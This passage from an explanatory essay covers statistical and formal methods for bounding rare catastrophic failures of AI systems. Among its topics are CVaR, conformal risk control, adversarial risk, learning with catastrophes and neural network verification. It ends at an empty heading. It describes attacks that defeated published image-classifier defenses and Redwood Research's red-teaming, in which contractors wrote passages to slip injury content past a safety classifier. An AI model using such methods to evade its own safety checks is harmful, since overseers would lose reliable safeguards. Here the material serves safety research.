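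If she knew that σ was 1,000, the margin for Catoni's estimator would be about 7.7, and she would correctly conclude that the average might be far above 0.1. But to know σ, she would already have to know about the catastrophes.

The median-of-means method can even hide a catastrophe that did occur. Suppose she splits the 100,000 answers into 20 blocks of 5,000, and one answer is catastrophic. The block containing it averages about 200 and the other 19 average about 0.1, so the median is still about 0.1, while the plain average would be about 10. The median is consistent with the method's guarantee, which allows for an error of about 30 when σ is 1,000. The method is designed to resist outliers, so it is poorly suited to finding them.

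Some methods do use the sample variance and remain valid. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals* warns that simply putting the sample variance in place of the true one doesn't always give a valid interval. The empirical Bernstein bound, in the form that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, corrects for this with an additional term:

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

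Here s² is the sample variance. In the example, the square-root term is only 0.003, but the last term is about 86. The last term depends only on M, n and δ, not on the test results. The tester can reduce it only by testing more or by showing that the largest loss a failure can cause is smaller than she feared.

### Which inputs fail

An average also leaves open where the failures are. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a model with a low expected risk can perform arbitrarily badly on any given input. For a group of inputs, we can calculate how badly. Let the group have mass q, meaning that a randomly drawn input belongs to it with probability q, and let R_G be the average loss within the group. The group contributes qR_G to the overall average, and the remaining inputs can't contribute less than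 zero, so

$$R_G \le \frac{R}{q}$$

If R is an error rate of 0.1%, the error rate can be as high as 1% for a group with 10% of the traffic, 10% for a group with 1%, and 100% for a group with 0.1%. For the assistant, the last group would send 10,000 requests a day. Those requests might all be in one language, or come from people with the same rare illness.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will probably lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, using a method whose ranges are right for 95% of patients. By the formula above, the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total and the method does well enough on older patients to compensate.

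### Why no method guarantees every input

The doctor would prefer a method that is right with 95% probability for each patient, whatever their age and symptoms. Statisticians call this a conditional guarantee, and they call a guarantee that holds on average over inputs a marginal guarantee. Conformal prediction, a family of methods developed by Vladimir Vovk and others since the 1990s, turns any model's predictions into ranges with a marginal guarantee for every input distribution. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a conditional guarantee for every input distribution is useless. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability, and outcomes can be any number, the ranges must have infinite length on average at almost every input.

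*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof that also applies when outcomes are limited to a fixed range. It compares the real world with one that differs only at a single input, which has no chance of appearing in the sample. In the changed world, the outcome for that input is equally likely to be anything in the allowed range. Samples from the two worlds look the same, so the method must predict the same range for that input in both. In the changed world, the predicted range has to contain the outcome 95% of the time, so it must cover at least 95% of the allowed outcomes on average. The same must then be true in the real world. A doctor who knows that the drug lowers blood pressure by between 0 and 100 mmHg would have to give ranges that average at least 95 mmHg wide.

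The same theorem applies to the assistant if we classify each outcome as either "acceptable" or "catastrophic". The method must then list, on average, at least 1.9 of the two outcomes as possible for the chosen request. It must therefore list both in at least 90% of tests, even if the assistant never fails.

Unlike a blood pressure reading, each exact wording of a written request has a small but nonzero probability. The proof still works, because the required 95% falls by at most n times that probability, where n is the sample size. For a wording with a probability of one in 10 billion and a sample of 100,000, it falls by at most 0.001 percentage points. A guarantee for an individual request is possible only when the request is common enough to have a fair chance of appearing in the sample.

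### Guarantees for groups

A tester might ask for a weaker guarantee that covers only groups above a certain size. She can get one from the average by using the formula R/q in reverse. To hold the error rate to 5% in every group with at least 10% of the inputs, she needs an overall rate of 0.5%. The doctor would then have to give ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients. Barber and colleagues prove that if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size, no distribution-free method can give substantially shorter ranges on average.

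She can do better if she names the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues' method checks the past errors within each named group that includes the patient and uses the widest range that any of those groups requires. How well it works depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is higher when the groups can divide up the inputs more freely. The ranges are close to the best of their type if this dimension is small compared with qn/(ln n)², which is about 75 for groups with at least 10% of the inputs and n = 100,000. Groups of patients who are similar on ten measurements have a VC dimension of 11, so such a guarantee may be achievable. When the dimension is at least about 2n, the earlier impossibility result applies again, in a slightly stronger setting.

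For rare catastrophes, naming a group does little unless the tester also collects more requests from it. A group with 0.1% of the traffic supplies about 100 of the assistant's 100,000 test requests. If all of those are acceptable, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 3% for the group. Dividing the overall ceiling of 3 in 100,000 by 0.1% also gives 3%, so after a clean test on normal traffic, the tester learns nothing more about the group by looking at it separately. But once she has named the group, she can collect more requests of that kind. With 100,000 of them, all answered acceptably, the ceiling for the group would fall to 3 in 100,000.

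### Random failures and fixed ones

A given rate of catastrophic answers can come from a small chance of failure on every request or from guaranteed failure on a few requests. If no request occurs twice in the sample, the tester can't tell which.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that more data can't always resolve this ambiguity. When inputs vary continuously, a tester can't estimate the average loss at each input as precisely as she likes without assumptions about how that average varies between inputs, even if all losses lie between 0 and 1. If the loss at each input has a variance of at least σ², a 95% confidence set for the average loss there must have an average width of at least 1.9σ², regardless of the sample size. For example, if every request had a 50% chance of failure, the variance would be 0.25 and the average width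 at least 0.475.

With a language model, the tester can send the same request a thousand times and measure how often the model fails on it. This resolves the ambiguity for the requests she tests. For the rest, she has to assume that similar requests have similar failure rates, and she can't confirm from the sample that this holds everywhere.

### What a low average does guarantee

An average-case bound still limits severe losses through Markov's inequality, which was also the first step in the proof of Hoeffding's bound. If a share P of answers each cost at least t, they contribute at least tP to the average. Therefore

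$$P(\text{loss} \ge t) \le \frac{R}{t}$$

Suppose the tester knows that the assistant's expected loss is at most 0.1, where a typing error counts as a loss of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 1 million. The table shows the resulting limits at 10 million requests a day.

| Loss of at least | Largest possible share of answers | Answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
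| 10,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

This guarantee is stronger for more severe losses. Without further assumptions, no tighter bound is possible for any single row, because a system might have a loss of exactly t with probability R/t and zero loss otherwise.

It depends, however, on an average that gives catastrophes their full weight. A bound on the zero-one loss isn't enough, because that loss never exceeds 1. The tester would need a clean test of 30 million answers to get the figure of 0.1, and the rule of three applied to those answers already limits catastrophes to one in 10 million. The same is true at every sample size n, because multiplying 3/n by M gives the bound on the expected loss, and dividing that bound by M in Markov's inequality gives 3/n again.

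### Is expected harm all that a decision needs?

A decision theorist could object to separating catastrophes from averages, because expected harm already includes severity and so gives a rare disaster the right weight. On the standard account of rational choice, the company should deploy the car if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. The limit of 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile came from this kind of reasoning.

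The objection identifies the right quantity, at least for people who accept that enough benefit can outweigh any harm, but it doesn't help us measure that quantity. Suppose the car completes 10 million test miles without a crash. The ceiling on its crash rate is 3 in 10 million, so its expected harm per mile could be anywhere from zero to thirty times the benefit of a faultless mile. The company should deploy the car if the expected harm is near zero, but scrap it if the harm is near the top of that range.

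A decision-maker can narrow the range with a prior, as the regulator did in the last section. She began with a 10% probability that the assistant fails catastrophically once in a million requests and lowered it to 9.1% after 100,000 clean answers. If a catastrophe is as harmful as a million typing errors, the expected harm per answer falls from 0.1 to 0.091. If it is as harmful as a billion, the expected harm falls from 100 to 91. Raising M from a million to a billion multiplies the expected harm by 1,000, a much larger change than the 9% reduction from the test.

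She can still make a rational decision with these numbers, but it depends almost entirely on her initial suspicion and her estimate of the damage. A colleague who began with a suspicion of one in 10,000 would calculate an expected harm about 1,000 times lower after the same test.

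## What do tail-risk guarantees add?

An average can look good because thousands of harmless answers outweigh a few terrible ones. Occasional large losses create the same problem for investors, and financial analysts have long measured an investment's worst outcomes as well as its average. A tester can use two of their measures to try to limit the worst answers directly.

### Value at risk and CVaR

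Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) both start from a fraction α of worst cases, such as the worst 1% of answers. VaR is the loss at the edge of that group, meaning the smallest number v such that at most a fraction α of answers have a loss greater than v. CVaR is the average loss within the group. Some papers label them by 1 − α, so a "99% CVaR" is the CVaR at α = 1%.

The assistant from the last section made a typing error, with a loss of 1, in one answer out of ten, and a catastrophic error, with a loss of 1 million, in one answer out of a million. At α = 1% its VaR is 1, because far fewer than 1% of answers have a loss greater than 1. The VaR would still be 1 if the loss from a catastrophe were a billion. The CVaR is about 101. Catastrophes make up one in 10,000 of the worst 1% of answers and contribute 100 to the average loss among them, and typing errors contribute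 the remaining 1.

Another problem with VaR is that combined risks can have a VaR greater than the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a company uses two independent systems, each of which breaks down on 0.8% of days. At α = 1%, each system has a VaR of zero, but at least one of them breaks down on about 1.6% of days, so the pair has a positive VaR. The CVaR of a total, however, is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is one of the properties a risk measure needs to be "coherent", and that CVaR is coherent while VaR is not.

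Most of the theory relies on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For a loss L,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(L-c)_+]}{\alpha} \right\}$$

Here (L − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. Raising c slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(L > c)/α times that amount. These effects balance when P(L > c) equals α, which makes c the VaR. The expression is then the VaR plus the average excess over it among the worst α of cases, which equals the average loss in those cases. The formula also works when many losses are equal, as they are for an assistant whose answers are nearly all harmless.

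### What the average already implies

The minimum over c can't be larger than the value at c = 0. If losses are never negative, that value is the expected loss divided by α, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

Lee, Park and Shin (2020) prove this in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* as part of a more general result, along with a proof that CVaR is never below R. Any bound on the average is therefore also a bound on the tail. After 100,000 clean test answers, the rule of three limits the rate of catastrophic answers to 3 in 100,000, so at most 0.3% of the worst 1% of answers are catastrophic.

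How much a separate tail measurement adds depends on how the losses are spread. If every answer had a loss of 0.02, the CVaR would be 0.02 at every α, while the bound computed from the expected loss, R/α, would be 2 at α = 1%. Measuring the tail directly would show that the worst answers were no worse than the rest, which the average alone can't show. But if fewer than a share α of answers cause any loss, the whole loss lies in the tail and the CVaR is exactly R/α. This is the case when the only errors are rare catastrophes. If they have probability p and severity M, the CVaR is pM/α, which is the expected loss divided by α and so adds no information to it.

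CVaR is also the highest average loss that can result from changing the mix of inputs, provided that no input becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, build their proof on this fact. This interpretation makes CVaR more useful for ordinary errors, because a bound at α = 1% covers every group that makes up at least 1% of requests, even if the tester hasn't named the groups in advance. The bound also covers distribution shifts in which no request becomes more than 100 times as common, but it doesn't cover requests that never occurred in the old distribution.

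### How much data the tail needs

Only about αn of the tester's n losses fall in the worst fraction α. With 100,000 test answers and α = 0.1%, she estimates CVaR from the 100 largest losses.

Suppose the loss is 1 with a probability of one in a million and 0 otherwise. The true CVaR at α = 0.1% is one in a million divided by one in a thousand, or 0.001. A test with 100,000 samples estimates it by averaging the 100 largest losses. In 90.5% of such tests no failure occurs, so the estimate is zero. If one failure occurs, the estimate is 1/100, ten times the true value. No single test can give an estimate close to 0.001, although the estimates average 0.001 over many tests.

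For other loss distributions, the estimate is not right on average. Lee and colleagues point out that it tends to be too low, because the formula picks the value of c that minimizes the result for the particular sample.

To get a guarantee, the tester has to add a margin. For losses between 0 and M, Lee and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all candidate systems at once,

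$$\left|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\right| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(2\,\mathfrak{R}_n + \frac{M\,(2+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)})}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The hat marks the estimate from the sample. The complexity term 𝔑ₙ is the expected Rademacher average, which measures how well the candidates' losses can match random noise. It is zero for one finished system evaluated on a held-out test. With M = 1, 95% confidence and 100,000 answers, the margin is 0.0124/α. That is 0.12 for the worst 10% of answers and 1.24 for the worst 1%. A margin of 1.24 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

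Mhammedi and colleagues have a bound that improves when the test results are good. It applies to losses between 0 and 1 and to systems drawn from a distribution Q, as in other PAC-Bayes bounds. Its largest terms have the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{27\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\,K}{5\,\alpha n}} + \frac{27\,K}{5\,\alpha n}$$

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the distribution fixed in advance, plus a logarithmic term that is about 7 in this example. The sample size appears only as αn, the number of observations in the tail. If the test is clean, the estimated CVaR is zero and the first term vanishes, but the second remains. At α = 0.1% and a divergence of zero, it is about 0.38.

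Dividing the rule-of-three bound by α gives 0.03 for the same test. So after a clean test, a simple average-case bound gives a limit on the tail about twelve times lower than the limit from a theorem designed for tails. The comparison is not quite fair, because the bound from Mhammedi and colleagues also covers systems fitted to the same data. But with a divergence of 10,000, the figure used earlier for a trained network, their bound exceeds 1 for every α below about 54%.

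The number of samples needed can rise more steeply in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study learners that apply a risk measure at every step. For CVaR, they find that the number of samples must grow with 1/α², so a tail ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many.

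### Losses with heavy tails

These bounds assume a known largest loss, or else losses whose extremes become improbable very quickly. Mulumudi and colleagues replace that with a weaker assumption, that the average of Lᵏ is at most a known number B, for some k between 1 and 2. The variance may then be infinite. They bound the gap between the true and the estimated CVaR of a fixed system by

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,B^{1/k}\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(k-1)/k}$$

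As k approaches 2, the exponent approaches 1/2 and halving the margin takes four times as much data, as with Hoeffding's inequality. At k = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and at k = 1.1 about 2,000 times. Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that, without stronger assumptions, no learning method for choosing among many candidates can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If the test answers depend on one another but the dependence fades quickly, n/ln n replaces n, so 100,000 answers count as about 8,700.

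The tester still has to know B in advance. As with the variance in the last section, a tester who estimated B from a test containing no catastrophe would get a value that is far too low. In the assistant's case, B is about 1,000 at k = 1.5. Even with the right B, the margin at α = 1% would be about 670, while the true CVaR is 101.

Choosing between systems by their estimated CVaR can also pick the worse one. Mulumudi and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed losses, a single observation can reverse the choice, even if one system is clearly better on the true distribution. The probability of such a reversal falls only as a power of the sample size.

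### Bounds from ranked losses

A tester can avoid averages and moments altogether by sorting the test losses from smallest to largest. Statisticians call the sorted values order statistics. The largest test loss is below the VaR only if every one of the n draws missed the worst α of cases, which has probability at most

$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

This is the formula for a clean test, with α in place of p. So the largest loss in the sample is a valid 95% upper bound on the VaR if α is at least about 3/n, or 3 in 100,000 for the assistant. For a larger α, the tester can use a smaller loss from the sample. At α = 0.1%, she expects 100 losses in the tail and will almost always get at least 84, so the 84th largest loss is a valid bound. For an α below 3/n, no loss in the sample is a valid bound, so she can only use M.

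*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that extends this idea to the whole loss distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a loss is at most x. If the loss varies continuously, the values of F at the n sorted losses behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the loss distribution is. A tester can therefore calculate numbers b₁ to bₙ in advance such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F at every sorted loss is at least the corresponding b. Ties between losses only make the bounds more conservative.

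She then assumes the worst distribution that fits these limits. She assigns the probability between each pair of adjacent sorted losses to the higher loss, and the probability above the largest loss, 1 − bₙ, to M. Any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles can't be higher for the true distribution than for this pessimistic one. One calculation therefore gives valid bounds on the expected loss and on the VaR and CVaR at every α. To compare several candidate systems, she divides δ by the number of systems.

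The choice of list matters most at the top of the loss distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality allows the same margin everywhere, and with 100,000 losses it leaves 0.39% of the probability above the largest observed loss, the same margin as Hoeffding's inequality. Snell and colleagues adapt the Berk–Jones test statistic, which is more sensitive in the tails, to focus on the part of the distribution that CVaR depends on. But any valid list must leave a probability of at least 1 − δ^(1/n) above the largest observed loss, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. After a clean test, the bound on CVaR is therefore at least about 3M/(αn), the same figure obtained earlier from the rule of three and division by α.

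*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is less conservative in the rest of the distribution. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If no two losses are equal, every way of distributing a given number of future losses among the bins is equally likely. The method considers all or a random sample of these possibilities and counts each future loss as the largest value in its bin. In tests with 200 calibration examples, it brought the actual risk much closer to the target than earlier valid methods did. In the best case, on an image-labeling task, the average gap fell from 0.309 to 0.066.

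The same calculation shows that the worst loss in a test does little to limit future losses. The next loss has a 1/(n + 1) chance of landing in the top bin, above everything in the sample. Suppose the assistant's reviewers score harm finely enough that no two answers tie. We should then expect about 100 answers on the first day to be worse than the worst of the 100,000 test answers, with a 99% chance of at least one. Shi and colleagues assign all of them the largest possible loss, because the sample contains no information about how much worse they are.

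### Tuning a system to meet a target

The methods above measure a finished system. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed from conformal prediction, adjusts the system until its expected loss is below a chosen target r. Suppose the assistant gives each answer a confidence score and declines to answer when the score is below a threshold t. A declined request counts as no loss, so raising t can only lower the loss. The tester picks the lowest threshold for which

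$$\frac{n\,\hat{R}(t) + M}{n+1} \le r$$

The left-hand side is the average of n + 1 losses, the n in the sample and one future loss that she assumes is the maximum, M. The future request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 requests, so if she knew all their losses and set the threshold by the true average, the expected loss on the future request would be at most r. Because she assumes M, she never picks a threshold lower than the one she would set with the true average.

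This guarantee also bounds an average, so it has the same kind of floor. Even if the sample contains no losses, the left-hand side is M/(n + 1). For the assistant, the lowest target she can certify is about 1 catastrophic answer in 100,000, or about 100 a day. If a catastrophe counts as a million typing errors, that target is about ten typing errors per answer. The floor is 1/n rather than 3/n only because the guarantee averages over possible samples instead of holding with 95% confidence.

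Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examined a stricter version of the method in which, with 90% confidence, the average loss among the answers actually released has to be at most r. If the model's average loss before any filtering is μ, some targets are out of reach unless it withholds many answers. Let s be the share of answers it releases. These contribute at most rs to μ, and the withheld ones contribute at most M(1 − s). Adding the two and solving for the withheld share gives

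$$1 - s \ge \frac{\mu - r}{M - r}$$

No statistical technique can avoid this, because it is a fact about averages. A model reaches the minimum only if its confidence scores identify the worst answers perfectly and every withheld answer has the maximum loss.

Kotte applied the formula to four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on six datasets. On the five that tested name recognition, factual questions and multiple-choice exams, every model's average loss was above the 10% target. To meet the target, the smallest model would have had to withhold at least 82% of its answers to a set of search-engine questions, and the largest at least 8% on a humanities exam. Extracting data into a fixed format was the only task on which all four models could be certified.

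A larger comparison covered 716 settings, with six models, eight datasets, several confidence scores and targets between 5% and 20%. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a newer method based on betting 80. In the main run, none of the certified settings exceeded its target on the test data. Few settings could be certified partly because the confidence scores were poor guides to answer quality. The best general-purpose score, the agreement among ten sampled answers, ranked good answers above bad ones between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Larger models had lower error rates, so models stronger than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, would be able to meet more of the targets.

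The guarantee failed when the data changed. When Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and the other two released almost nothing. Adjusting the threshold during use didn't help, but a monitor that received the correct answer to every question, including those the model declined, had no violations. Kotte proves that without feedback on withheld answers, no method that releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes in the data.

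Preventing rare catastrophes may require withholding very few answers. If an assistant fails catastrophically on one request in a million and the target is one in a billion, it needs to decline only about one request in a million, provided it declines the right ones. But to confirm with 95% confidence that it meets the target, a tester would need about 3 billion released answers without a catastrophe.

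### As the tail shrinks

A tester worried about a single catastrophe might keep lowering α so that her guarantee covers only the worst cases. The table shows the result for the earlier example, where the loss is 1 on one request in a million and zero otherwise, after 100,000 test answers that all had zero loss.

| α | Test answers in the tail | True CVaR | Ceiling from the rule of three | Ceiling from Mhammedi and colleagues |
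|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.3 | no information |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.1 | no information | no information |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 1 | no information | no information |

As α falls, the true CVaR rises until α equals the failure probability, and then stays at 1. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the largest loss that has any chance of occurring, so a bound on it would be a worst-case guarantee. The ceiling on CVaR rises faster than the true value and reaches 1 at α = 3/n, where it no longer excludes any possible value.

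To limit catastrophes to one in 10 million answers, or an average of one a day, the tester would have to show that the VaR at α = 1 in 10 million is below the catastrophic level. That takes about 30 million clean answers, the same number the rule of three requires for bounding the failure rate directly. With fewer, she would have to assume something about the part of the tail she hasn't seen, such as the shape of its decline.

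## Can a worst-case guarantee be had instead?

A tester who can't collect 30 million clean answers could try to prove that no input makes the system fail. Such a proof would cover rare inputs as fully as common ones.

### From "on average" to "for every input"

A worst-case guarantee has the form

$$\ell(f(x)) \le t \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

where S is a set of inputs and t is the largest acceptable loss. No probability appears in it, so it also holds for inputs that an attacker picks and after a distribution shift, provided the inputs stay inside S.

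Testing can establish a worst-case guarantee only if S is small enough to test completely. Otherwise, the guarantee has to come from reasoning about the system's internal workings, which the two-system argument doesn't rule out.

A proof also needs exact definitions of S and of failure. Both are easy to define for an image classifier. S can be all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a few brightness steps per pixel, and a failure is a change of label. For the assistant, S might be all requests of 1,000 words, which is a clear definition even though a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 of them. Failure is harder to define, because a proof needs a formula or program that decides whether any given answer is catastrophic, and nobody has one. A developer could train a second network to make that decision, and it could be slow and thorough because it wouldn't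 have to run in service. But the guarantee would then cover only the catastrophes that the second network detects.

### Adversarial risk

In their paper on adversarial risk, Uesato and colleagues define worst-case risk as the largest loss on any input that can occur. They give two reasons why nobody can simply compute it. The number of inputs to search grows exponentially with their dimension, and the search would need the correct output for every input, which is what the system was supposed to learn.

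They therefore use a local stand-in. An attacker starts from an ordinary input x with a known correct output y and may change x by at most a distance ε. The adversarial risk is the average, over ordinary inputs, of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here N_ε(x) is the set of possible inputs within distance ε of x. If ε is small enough, the correct output stays the same throughout this set, so nobody has to label the altered inputs.

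The formula still has an average on the outside. Suppose a tester had a perfect search method and found no failure near any of 100,000 sampled inputs. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 100,000 inputs could still have a failure nearby.

Nobody has a perfect search method, so testers usually run an optimization algorithm that changes the input step by step to increase the loss. A bad input found this way proves that the system can fail, but an unsuccessful search may mean only that the algorithm was weak. The measured risk is therefore never higher than the true adversarial risk on the same inputs, and can be much lower. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the system's obscurity to that attack.

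They showed how large it can be by using stronger methods to attack published defenses for image classifiers. The table gives the share of images that each defended classifier still labeled correctly. The attacker could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255 for PixelDefend and adversarial training, and by up to 2 steps for the others.

| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
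|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves each image toward what a generative model considers typical) | 75% | 10% or less |
| Denoising network | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (trains the classifier on attacked images) | 47% | 47% |

The denoising network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks. Its developers had tested it with images designed to fool the undefended classifier, and it cleaned those up well. Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and the classifier together as one network and reduced the accuracy to zero. They could not attack JPEG compression the same way, because its rounding steps have no usable gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Instead, they estimated a direction by nudging the image both ways along random directions and comparing the losses.

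Adversarial training withstood the gradient-free attack, which succeeded on only 0.2% of images where the ordinary gradient attack had failed. Uesato and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient attack is close to the best possible against adversarially trained networks, though they call the evidence far from conclusive.

A failed search can still be better evidence than a clean random test. The regulator's 10% suspicion of a rare failure fell only to 9.1% after 100,000 clean random requests. If she knew that a search finds such a failure 90% of the time when one exists, an unsuccessful search would lower her suspicion to 1.1%. But the 90% is hard to justify. The denoiser's developers would have given a high figure for their attack, when the true figure was close to zero.

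### Learning with catastrophes

Alignment researchers have extended this kind of search from single inputs to whole sequences of events. In a 2016 model called learning with catastrophes, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. The agent should earn a high reward without ever producing a catastrophic transcript.

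During training, the developer can consult an oracle that decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a person who reads transcripts. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so the developer can look for catastrophes before the agent has acted in the world. The developer can't consult it during a real episode because there isn't time.

With unlimited use of the oracle, the developer can make any competent learning algorithm safe. Before each real episode, she runs the agent in every possible environment. If any of the resulting transcripts is catastrophic, she adds it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrains the agent and searches again. The process ends because a competent learner needs only a limited number of such corrections to find a policy that avoids catastrophes.

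Searching for the worst case avoids the 1-in-n limit, since the developer doesn't have to wait for rare situations to come up by chance. But the search can be very large. If the agent receives one of ten possible observations at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible sequences of observations.

Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second learner, the adversary, that acts as the environment. The adversary gets a reward of +1 if the agent's transcript is catastrophic and −1 otherwise. Before each real episode, the agent and adversary play up to a fixed number of games. If the adversary wins one, both learn from it and the count restarts. If it wins none, the agent goes on to the real episode.

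The developer then has to assume that the real environment can't cause a catastrophe if the adversary couldn't. Playing 1,000 games without a win for the adversary doesn't establish this. If the adversary has stopped learning and the games are independent, the rule of three limits its chance of winning a game to 0.3%, but that limit applies only to this adversary. Failures may also become harder to find as the search goes on. Suppose it takes 2^k seconds to find the kth failure. A year of searching then finds 24 failures, and a second year finds only one more. The next failure could easily occur in the real world, which is much larger than any training process.

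### Can any agent be safe whatever happens?

The model assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript in any possible environment. One objection is that such a policy may not exist. Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and the oracle labels a transcript catastrophic whenever it contains a report of an explosion. If there is a possible environment in which the plant explodes regardless of what the agent does, every policy fails there, and training cannot help.

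To avoid this, the developer has to restrict the environments or have the oracle judge the agent's actions instead of the outcome. The original definition is already closer to judging actions, because it counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and we could expect it to handle them.

The objection still shows a limit of the guarantee. An agent that never takes an action it could have known to be catastrophic may still be running the plant when it explodes for reasons nobody foresaw. Judging actions is also harder for the oracle than judging outcomes. A person can recognize an explosion, but an advanced system might take a harmful action that looks harmless to that person. The proposed remedy is an oracle of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the agent, but nobody has yet shown how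 to build one reliably.

### Redwood Research's experiment

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested adversarial training on a task chosen to resemble catastrophe avoidance. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Fictional injury was a useful substitute for catastrophe because it is hard to define with a formula but fairly easy for a person to recognize.

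The classifier rejected anything even slightly suspicious, which barely reduced the quality of the stories. On ordinary story openings, it cut the rate of continuations that described an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. At 10 million continuations a day, about 300 would still describe an injury.

Contractors then tried to write passages that would get an injury past the classifier. Some used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers added the successful passages to the training data and retrained the classifier. After retraining, the average time a contractor took to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

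The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. In a follow-up later in 2022, Redwood wrote that it had fallen well short of this. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly drawn examples, and people could still find blatant failures. But Redwood did not consider this a clear negative result, because better training choices might have worked. It later shifted much of its work to AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them.

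The doubled search time helps against attackers with limited patience. But it doesn't bound the number of remaining failures, and a search that still succeeds within an hour shows that there are some.

### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof. The most successful tools combine bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, with branch-and-bound, which divides the set when those limits are too loose.

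A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an output above 1.5 is a failure. The simplest form of bound propagation gives each unit a range. Each of the two units lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which doesn't rule out a failure.

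The limit is too high because the two units can't both be large at once. The verifier can account for this by splitting the input range at zero. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0, and when x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0. In both cases y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so this proves the property without testing individual inputs.

Linear bound propagation gives the same answer without splitting, because it expresses each limit in terms of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two limits cancels x and leaves 1.

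In a larger network, linear limits are usually too loose at first. The verifier then picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and considers the two cases separately. It drops a case once the limits prove it safe, stops if it finds a real failure, and otherwise splits again. Once it has fixed the sign of every unit's input, the network is linear within that case, so the verifier can settle the question exactly. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could require up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good limits matter because they let the verifier drop most cases early.

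### What current verifiers can handle

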